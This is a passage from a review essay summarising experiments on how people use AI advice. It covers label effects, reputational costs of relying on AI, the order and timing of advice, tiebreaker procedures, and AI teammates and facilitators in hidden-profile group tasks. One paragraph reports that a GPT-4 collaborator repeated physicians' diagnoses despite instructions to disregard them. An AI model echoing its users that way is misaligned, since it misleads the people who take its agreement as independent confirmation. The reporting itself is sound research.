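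Other results suggest that much of the apparent resistance to AI comes from not having seen its work. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. The 642 participants chose between a human and an AI adviser, in one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
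|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources shown | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | 46.3% |

Showing the advice reduced the preference for a human by 19 points, and hiding the sources reduced it by another 7. Only the second drop measures the effect of the labels on advice people had read. The first is harder to interpret because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would rather receive, while the others said which advice was more useful.

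Even the 7 points may reflect respect for a human expert rather than dislike of AI, since both labels appeared together. An experiment needs unlabelled advice as a baseline to tell the two explanations apart. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) sets out such a design for financial advice, with labels that are correct, missing or false. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) made the same comparison and found that people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label, which is close to a medium-sized effect. If people favour advice labelled as an expert's, AI would be at a disadvantage in a direct comparison even if they had nothing against machines.

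An AI label can even help. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people assessing matches at the 2024 Olympic Games were slightly more confident in their own assessments when the information they received was labelled as coming from an AI rather than from an expert.

Approval and confidence also poorly predict what people do with advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and the chatbots did offer more facts and justify their recommendations more often. Yet people who talked to a chatbot donated no differently from those who talked to a human or to nobody. A label that changes how people rate financial advice might likewise have little effect on what they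 do with their money.

These experiments show that a machine label can reduce the influence of identical advice, but they do not show that people are generally prejudiced against machines. They also do not show how much a label reduces accuracy when a person and an AI know different facts, because the debates measured persuasion and the ethics and finance experiments measured preferences and ratings.

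### Being seen to rely on AI

People may also avoid AI because of how relying on it looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category, saw an AI recommendation, and could then switch to it or keep their own answer. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

An HR specialist would score the workers, and some would return for a second job at double the pay. In the private condition, workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task, again with AI help.

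When reliance was made visible, workers switched less often, in 26.2 percent of cases rather than 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and workers did not get better at choosing when to switch.

Neither distrust nor prejudice can explain this difference, because the AI, its stated accuracy and its label were the same in every condition. In Almog's model, someone who judges the AI correctly can still underuse it. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right. If switching hurts their reputation, they will switch only when the AI's advantage is large enough to make up for the harm. Suppose the AI has an 85 percent chance of being right, and the worker is 80 percent sure of their own answer but considers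 looking dependent as bad as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. The worker will keep their own answer, although switching would raise the chance of being right by 5 points.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a quality to emphasise in public feedback on their work. When workers expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. The other two options, effort and skill, became less popular.

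The fear seems to have been justified. When some of the workers later rated one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on accuracy. Reassurance did not help. In a third condition, workers knew that the specialist had heard about their strong records on the platform, but still relied on AI less than workers in the private condition.

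Image concerns explain only part of the shortfall. A worker who always accepted the recommendation would have been right about 85 percent of the time. Workers whose reliance was visible fell about 8.6 points short of that, and those whose reliance was private fell 5.9 points short, so visibility accounts for about a third of the gap in this experiment. The share could be larger in a hospital or court, where colleagues know each other and nobody has told them to judge only accuracy. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative AI.

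### AI teammates that people did not identify

Hiding an AI's identity would prevent it from disrupting a group if prejudice were the only cause of the disruption. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 people in three-member groups that talked by text for ten minutes. Some groups included one or two AI agents, but nobody knew this in advance. The researchers instructed each agent to be either supportive or contrarian. Contrarian agents questioned the others' assumptions and challenged any emerging agreement.

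Participants correctly identified only 30.8 percent of the AI teammates. They also mistook 27.6 percent of the human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

In groups of two people and one contrarian agent, people felt less safe speaking up than in all-human groups, by 0.67 standard deviations, and independent raters rated the discussions 0.86 standard deviations worse. A supportive agent improved the discussions by 0.59 standard deviations but did not significantly affect how safe people felt. These results held after the researchers adjusted for how well each participant had identified their teammates.

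The experiment shows that an AI teammate's manner can discourage people from speaking even when few of them realise that it is a machine. It does not measure prejudice, because no group knew that it had an AI member. Testing whether disclosure does further harm, through prejudice or through mistrust within the team, would require adding groups that are told about the AI. Feeling less safe did not always mean learning less. In one task, people ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a winter crash, first alone and then after the discussion. Those who had talked with another person and a contrarian agent improved by almost 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

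## Experiments on the order and timing of AI input

The same advice can have different effects depending on when people receive it. If they see the AI's answer before forming their own, they may lean towards it and be less likely to look for facts the AI lacks. They may ignore the answer if they see it after making up their minds.

Either order can lead to a mistake in the earlier pneumonia example, where the X-ray and the patient's history together give log-odds of −0.5 and the physician should not treat. If the AI first reports +1.0, a 73 percent chance of pneumonia, and the physician accepts it without asking about the history, the physician treats the patient needlessly. Now suppose the physician settles on −0.5 first, but the AI has also found a faint sign worth +0.8, which raises the correct total to +0.3. A physician who ignores the AI then fails to treat someone who probably has pneumonia.

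Researchers often attribute both mistakes to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers, whether it is the AI's or one's own. To study it, they show everyone the same cases and the same AI output, but ask only some people for a provisional judgment before seeing the output. Both groups end up with the same information, so ideal reasoners would reach the same final answers in either group.

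### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those scoring 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional judgments before seeing the output and could then revise them.

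The radiologists who saw the output from the start followed it more often. They marked 71 percent of flagged findings as present, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first. The researchers also compared findings just below and just above the 60 percent threshold. The AI rated these findings almost equally but flagged only the higher ones. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share marked as present rose from 20 percent just below the threshold to 48 percent just above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25 to 40 percent.

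People who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, equivalent to about 5 percent of the judgments on which they had disagreed with the AI.

The order made little difference to accuracy, which was 91 percent when the AI output came first and 90 percent when it came second. Someone who always answered "absent" would have been right 93 percent of the time, because only 7 percent of the findings were present, according to the majority of a separate group of radiologists. A more useful measure is the share of findings marked as present that really were present, which was 42 percent with the output first, 39 percent with it second, and 52 percent for the AI alone. With so few participants, the difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

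A small overall difference can also result from larger effects that offset each other. The table shows accuracy on findings where radiologists usually agree, because the right answer is clearest for those.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output first | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional judgment first | 94% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's output first added 2 points where the AI was right and subtracted 4 where it was wrong. If these estimates were exact, seeing it first would be better whenever the AI was right on more than two-thirds of findings. The estimates are too imprecise to rely on this threshold, but they illustrate how the better order can depend on the AI's accuracy.

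*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) focuses on cases where the AI is wrong. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and in the last case its rating contradicted the testimony. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, which they then had to confirm or change. The others confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, and then gave their own judgment.

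In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who had. This advantage did not last once participants went on to confirm or change the AI's rating. At that step, 43 percent of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. The wrong advice more often made people unsure than convinced them. Of the 150 participants, 67 chose "medium" at this step and only 25 agreed with the wrong rating.

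In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. As in the first experiment, people who had not seen the AI's rating judged better in the cases where the AI was wrong, of which there were three. When the testimony pointed to innocence, they rated the defendant's guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen the AI's rating. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But after both groups had confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, about 30 percent of each group were right in all three cases.

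The veterinary radiologists kept almost all of their provisional judgments, but many of the people judging defendants gave theirs up. The radiologists were experts doing familiar work, which may have made them more confident. The screens also differed. A radiologist who did nothing kept their own answer, whereas the people judging defendants started from the AI's rating and had to press a button to either confirm or change it.

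### Two medical experiments that favour different orders

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, had physicians diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Some received AI advice together with the clinical information, some after making an initial diagnosis, and some not at all. Physicians did best when the advice came after their initial diagnosis and worst with no advice.

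The physicians' spoken reasoning suggests an explanation. Those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis.

A randomised trial of diagnosis with a large language model tended towards the opposite result. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The system could also produce a table comparing the two sets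 of diagnoses, with criticisms of each.

Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The second group had scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's output, and the AI alone scored 87 percent. Both orders therefore improved on physicians working alone (augmentation), but neither outperformed the AI alone, as synergy would require. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points).

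Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, when the AI's input came first. The interval around that difference is 1.1 to 16 points, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so this is only modest evidence for putting the AI first.

The physicians who answered first still used the AI's input. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They had to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep their answers. The system usually showed them the points of disagreement, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to find the disagreements themselves among 33 findings.

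An earlier trial with the same cases and the ordinary version of GPT-4 had found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new design, since unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. Experience could also explain part of the improvement, since 32 percent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

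The AI in the trial also appears to have been influenced by the physicians. When they answered first, the AI received their answers, although the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had received them, and in 3 percent when it had answered first. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because physicians in the AI-first group could see the AI's list before they wrote their own. But if an AI repeats the physician's view, a physician who takes its agreement as confirmation is committing correlation neglect. Preventing this requires the AI to answer before it receives the physician's provisional judgment, even if the physician sees its answer later.

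### Why the results conflict

The results probably disagree partly because the AIs differed in accuracy. Judging first partly protects people from wrong advice, so it looks better in experiments where the advice is often wrong. Agudo and colleagues made the AI wrong in a third of the cases and based their main comparisons on those. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, seeing the AI's rating hurt people's judgments when it was wrong and helped when it was right. In the two cases where it was right, 63 percent of people who had seen the rating judged both correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who had not. This benefit disappeared in the second experiment, so it is less certain than the harm from wrong advice.

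The AI's accuracy cannot fully explain the result of Yin and colleagues, because their physicians became better at distinguishing good advice from bad. How much people engage with late advice may also matter. Physicians who have to think aloud may find it harder to skip the AI's reasons than radiologists who have already filled in a form. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice also found the AI less useful. No experiment has yet varied how much people must engage with late advice while keeping the cases, the AI and the order the same, so this remains a hypothesis.

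These experiments also provide little evidence about complementary information. The veterinary radiologists saw the same X-rays as the AI, and the physicians in the randomised trial read the same case descriptions as the AI. Agudo and colleagues gave their participants no private facts either. Seeing the AI's answer first could do more harm if it stops a physician from asking about the patient's history, because the AI cannot supply a fact it never received.

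### When following the AI is not a bias

People can be right to follow AI advice even if they would be more accurate without it on the cases where it is wrong. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that researchers often confuse anchoring with the sensible use of information. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45 percent. Unlike AI advice, which usually contains information about the answer, the wheel contained none, so it should not have influenced their guesses.

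Suppose a person is 70 percent sure that a student will pass a course, and an AI that is right 85 percent of the time predicts that the student will fail. If the two judgments rest on independent evidence, the student has a 71 percent chance of failing, so the person should adopt the AI's answer. That answer will still be wrong in 29 percent of such cases. If a researcher looked only at those errors, the person would appear to rely on the AI too much, even though no other policy would do better with the same information.

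Collins applies this argument to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass. The researchers told the workers the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that confirmed this. In the first experiment's main task, the AI was only 58 percent accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed some of its predictions. Workers who followed the wrong predictions were acting reasonably given what they had been told.

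The second experiment in that study is more relevant to complementary information, because workers could see three facts that the AI lacked, including how many hours a student studied. Workers who saw the AI's predictions were less accurate than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, but more accurate when it was right. Measures that led workers to reject more of the wrong predictions also led them to reject more of the correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The workers disagreed with the AI on some cases but did only about as well as it did overall.

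This objection is strong against any study that only counts how often people follow wrong advice, but weaker against experiments that vary the order, because both groups end up with the same information. When veterinary radiologists accept 71 percent of flags in one order and 65 percent in the other, at least one group is not making the best use of the AI.

The difference does not show whether the radiologists who judged first were too stubborn or the others too compliant. It could be stubbornness, since the AI was more accurate than both groups. Collins argues that stubbornness is the more common problem, and reanalyses data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues on people who had chosen to use a forecasting model. Those who could change ten of its forecasts made them less accurate on average. Those who could adjust forecasts only by a limited amount made them neither better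 nor worse.

### Advice that comes too late

Advice is no use to someone whose decision is already final. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied this in the emergency care of injured children, where information arrives bit by bit and delay can be dangerous. They asked 35 medical professionals to decide whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had to decide within 30 seconds of its end. In half of the 12 cases, an AI display recommended what to do, but only after the report had finished.

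Participants answered and moved on to the next patient before the system's recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was incorrect. About a third of the recommendations therefore could not have influenced the decision. Across all the cases, participants made about half of their initial decisions before hearing the physical examination findings.

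Advice that appeared while participants were still working on a case often had no effect either. When a correct recommendation arrived after participants had chosen the wrong answer, they switched to the right one 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times. Participants made more correct decisions with recommendations than with no AI support. But their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the recommendation was correct, so there is little evidence that the advice itself caused the improvement. The display also summarised each patient's vital signs and injuries during the report, which may have helped.

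A recommendation shown early can still change what the team does, but the AI has to make it before it has all the facts. A later one may be more accurate but arrive after the team has committed to a course of action. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the system organise information as it comes in and make a recommendation once it has enough.

Time pressure may strengthen the influence of whichever answer comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments on non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed the AI's prediction at the start, and people with more time were more likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. The first result is weak because, as Collins notes, it barely reached statistical significance.

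Advice can also come so quickly that people have no view of their own to compare with it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and had two and a half seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or non-target. One AI system answered at once and was right 78 percent of the time. Another took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time.

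| | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Slow AI | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced blind compliance, while a delay let people form their own impression. The experiment cannot establish this, because the slow AI was also more accurate. People may also have answered some trials before the slow AI did, in which case its mistakes could not have misled them. Weighting the results by how often each AI was right gives an estimated accuracy of about 79 percent for people with the fast AI and 87 percent for people with the slow one. The fast group did about as well as its AI alone, and the slow group did slightly worse than its AI alone, even though it resisted more of the AI's errors than the fast group did.

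The researchers also simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. When the fast AI was wrong, simulated teams of eight were right only 74 percent of the time, because members tended to make the same mistake. When the slow AI was wrong, these teams were always right, but that result rests on only about 15 cases, since the AI was right in 90 percent of 150 trials. The result for the fast AI still illustrates that adding people does little to correct an error they have all taken from the same source.

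### Independent judgments with a tiebreaker

One way to prevent both kinds of anchoring is never to show people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tiebreaks. For each case, they took the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI, then worked out what the procedure would have decided. They compared the results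 with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

When the person initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it in only 34 percent of cases, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 percent. When the AI was wrong, people with advice kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of cases, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47 percent.

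Only the AI was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and only the first person was right in 13. The table applies these rates to those 34 cases and also shows what would have happened if the AI had always prevailed.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when only the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when only the first person was right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
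| Independent second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The tiebreaker gains 3.5 cases over the person with advice, roughly matching the measured gain of 4.45 points, which the researchers estimated separately. When the AI disagreed, it was right more often than wrong, so the procedure gained more than it lost by accepting the AI's answer more often.

But these averages also imply that the tiebreaker did no better than the AI alone. The tiebreaker overruled the AI in about 12 of the 34 cases and was right in only half of them. Synergy requires more than half of such decisions to be right. The results varied between datasets. The procedure reduced the shortfall where people with advice had done worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead where they had done better.

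The procedure would do better if people and AI made independent errors. Suppose a physician is right 70 percent of the time, an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and an equally skilled second physician breaks ties. With independent errors, the first physician and the AI would both be right in 56 of 100 cases and disagree in 38. The second physician would settle 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, adding 26.6 cases for a total of 82.6, compared with 80 for the AI alone. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right much less often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People evidently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, which limits how much a second opinion can help.

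Berger and colleagues also used *signal detection theory*, which separately measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and how reluctant they are to accept any, to explain why people who received advice did worse. People accepted 34 percent of correct dissenting advice and 20 percent of incorrect dissenting advice, so they could partly tell the two apart but were very reluctant to accept either. The model implies that with the same ability and no reluctance, they would accept about 59 percent of the correct advice and 41 percent of the incorrect advice, and would settle about 20 of the 34 disagreements correctly instead of 17.5.

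The balance between these problems varied by task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so accepting more advice would have helped greatly. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. They were not especially reluctant to accept advice on this task, but would have had to become much better at recognising correct advice to match the tiebreaker procedure.

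Explaining the AI's answer did not usually make people as accurate as the procedure did. The procedure was clearly more accurate than 11 of the 16 conditions in which people received some form of explanation. It was less accurate than three, all of them involving the fake hotel reviews. If people can barely do a task, asking a second person to break the tie is little better than chance.

The second person's skill also matters when the task is feasible. In five of the datasets, the researchers divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. People in the middle group did 3.3 points better with a tiebreaker from their own group than with AI advice, 9.7 points better with one from the top group, and 3.3 points worse with one from the bottom group. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest giving the disputed cases to senior staff.

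This takes more human work than showing people the AI's advice. Disagreements required a second person in 22 percent of cases for the book reviews and 49 percent for the hotel reviews, whereas people with advice always decided alone. Berger and colleagues did not test whether two people who had both seen the AI's answer would have done just as well, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from independence. Real tiebreakers might also behave differently from people who were just doing the task, because they would know that someone had already disagreed with the AI. The first person might take less care knowing that a colleague could be called in.

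A more serious drawback may be that, when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received the AI's advice. A hospital that keeps physicians involved mainly to catch the AI's dangerous errors might reasonably prefer to show them its advice and let them overrule it, even if this makes their decisions less accurate on average.

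## Experiments with teams that include an AI member

Most of the experiments described so far paired one person with one AI. A group can lose information in more places, because its members have to share what they know with one another as well as with the AI. Researchers study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which they control what each member knows.

### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, a group has to pool its facts to identify the best option. Suppose a physician, a nurse and an AI system are choosing between treatments A and B, and every fact in a treatment's favour counts equally. All three have the same five facts in favour of A. Six facts favour B, but each of the three has only a different two of them.

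| | Facts known for A | Facts known for B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 2 |
| Nurse | The same 5 | 2 others |
| AI system | The same 5 | The remaining 2 |
| All three together | 5 | 6 |

Each member alone prefers treatment A, although B is better, so the team would vote unanimously for the wrong treatment. Treating the three votes as independent support for A would be correlation neglect, because all three are based on the same five facts.

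If only the AI shares its two facts, the physician and the nurse each know five facts for A and four for B, so they still prefer A. At least one of them must also share what they know before anyone can see that B is better.

Human groups usually fail such tasks, as Stasser and Titus showed in 1985. One reason is that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. This can happen without any bias. If each of three people has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78 percent chance of coming up, compared with 40 percent for a fact only one of them knows. Once facts have been mentioned, groups also tend to repeat shared ones more often than unshared ones.

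Brodbeck and colleagues described two further causes in 2007. People arrive with preferences based on incomplete facts, and the group may then look for the majority position instead of pooling information. People also trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, an effect called *social validation*. No one else can confirm a fact that only one member has, so the group may give it little weight even after that member shares it. The same could happen to a fact that only the AI has.

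### Teams with a fully or partly informed AI

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave a hidden-profile task to 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best had seven good traits and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Every participant received 16 shared facts, which made the wrong candidates look better, and 8 facts that no other participant had. Participants memorised the facts, named their preferred candidate, and then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

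Twenty-five teams had three people. Another 28 had three people and a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that had all 40 facts and recommended the best candidate. The other 28 had two people and a chatbot that had only the facts the third person would have received and recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers told teams that the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much.

| | People only | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
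|---|---|---|---|
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% (7 of 25) | 68% (19 of 28) | 29% (8 of 28) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

(The figures for facts mentioned and recommendations followed come from the 70 discussions that the researchers managed to record.)

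Only the fully informed AI raised accuracy. Teams without it did little better than chance (25 percent). But this AI always recommended the best candidate, so a team could have been right every time by copying it. The result is augmentation without synergy. It is also little evidence of how well teams combine complementary information, because the AI had already pooled what the team members knew and had no information of its own to add.

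The teams with a partly informed AI are a better test, because the AI had eight facts that nobody else had. These teams did no better than the all-human teams, but with so few teams, the true difference could be as large as about 24 percentage points in either direction.

These teams mentioned more facts than the all-human teams did, but the increase may have come entirely from the AI. They mentioned about 14 of the 24 unshared facts. If this included all 8 of the AI's facts, the two people contributed only about 6 of their own 16, or 36 percent. All-human teams mentioned a similar share, 39 percent, so the AI's contributions may not have led people to share more of what they knew.

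The new facts also seldom changed anyone's mind. In all eight successful teams with a partly informed AI, and in six of the seven successful all-human teams, at least one person had preferred the best candidate from the start. Among teams with a fully informed AI, success did not depend on anyone's first preference.

Teams that got the AI to list all its facts did better than other teams only when the AI was fully informed. Of the 22 teams that obtained the full list from the fully informed AI, 18 chose the best candidate, compared with 1 of the other 6. With the partly informed AI, 5 of the 22 teams that obtained its full list chose the best candidate, compared with 3 of the other 6. The teams chose what to ask, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences between the teams.

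Zercher and colleagues attribute the failure of teams with the partly informed AI to mistrust and poor handling of the AI's input. These teams discussed the AI's unshared facts at length, but they questioned its answers more often and trusted it less. The researchers suggest that the mistrust came from a lack of social validation, because nobody could confirm the eight facts that only the partly informed AI had, whereas someone in the team could recognise any fact the fully informed AI listed. In the recorded discussions, teams often seemed more surprised by an unshared fact from the AI than by one from a person.

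This explanation is plausible but not established. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers offer their account of the process for later studies to test. They measured trust only after the discussion, so a confusing conversation could have caused the low trust rather than resulted from it. Some of the mistrust was also justified, because the AI's recommendation was wrong. The loss came from failing to combine the AI's facts with the team's own, not from rejecting that recommendation.

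The teams may also have struggled because they did not know what the AI knew. Effective human teams develop what Chen and colleagues call *transactive memory*, a shared understanding of who knows what. If a team had known that its AI had only one member's share of the facts, it could have ignored the AI's recommendation, as it should ignore any single member's preference, and asked the AI only for its facts. In the demand-forecasting experiments, knowing what data the algorithm used helped people in a similar way.

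The experiment did not test for prejudice, since all the teams with an AI knew that it was a chatbot.

### AI as a facilitator

An AI can also help a group by running the discussion, without contributing any facts. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

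Each city had ten facts, and the researchers scored it by subtracting the number of bad facts from the number of good ones. With all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the others 2 and 0. But with only the facts each person had, the second-best city scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both kinds had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to track pros and cons, but neither received any facts about the cities.

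| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, out of 30 | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which everyone shared a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Teams shared more information with the AI than in any other condition, and the differences were statistically significant. The AI achieved this mainly by drawing out the quietest members. It addressed someone directly in about two-thirds of its messages, compared with a quarter for human facilitators. Participants rated the AI as better than human facilitators at eliciting and summarising information, but also as more distracting.

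The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city 8 percentage points less often than groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the number of groups, a true improvement of more than about 6 points is unlikely.

Incomplete sharing explains only part of the failure. The table's last two rows show that many groups shared enough facts to find the best city but still chose wrongly. In 60 percent of the groups without a facilitator, adding up the facts in the chat would have identified the best city, but only 31 percent of those groups chose it. With the AI facilitator, the figures were 63 and 23 percent.

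Alsobay and colleagues found that groups gave too much weight to the city their members had preferred at first. When choosing between that city and the best one, groups responded almost twice as strongly to facts about the city they had first preferred. This is consistent with people defending their first preferences, although the experiment did not test that directly. Discussing extra facts may also have left groups less time to think about them.

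A later experiment had more success. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, all three members knew the same four ratings, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. Each member's private ratings favored a different candidate.

The facilitator in this experiment was built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Whenever someone sent a message, the system scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 by how much each was likely to help: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or playing devil's advocate by proposing another candidate when the group was agreeing too quickly. It intervened only if a response scored above 70. In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, while in others each person had a private facilitator whose messages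 nobody else could see.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 32.6% (15 of 46) | 56.5% (26 of 46) | 56.5% (26 of 46) |
| Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Shared and private facilitators each raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points. Better sharing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because groups with private facilitators succeeded as often as those with a shared one but did not mention significantly more unshared facts than groups without a facilitator. Even with a shared facilitator, groups mentioned fewer than half of the unshared facts about the best candidate.

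Part of the gain may reflect more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group that split two to one in favour of that candidate counted as a failure. If the facilitator persuaded the third person to go along, the success rate would rise even if the group used its information no better. Facilitated groups sent almost 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously.

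The experiments also differed in ways that could explain their results. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The groups choosing a city had to decide for themselves whether each fact counted for or against a city. The devil's advocate may also have helped by challenging early favourites, whereas the facilitator in the city experiment mostly collected and summarised. Group size and the AI model also differed, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

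### Teammates that talk too much

An AI that participates fully in a conversation can crowd out the people. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 17 teams of three students with 16 teams of two students and an AI. The teams spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI ran on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and played a fixed character named Clever Lamarr.

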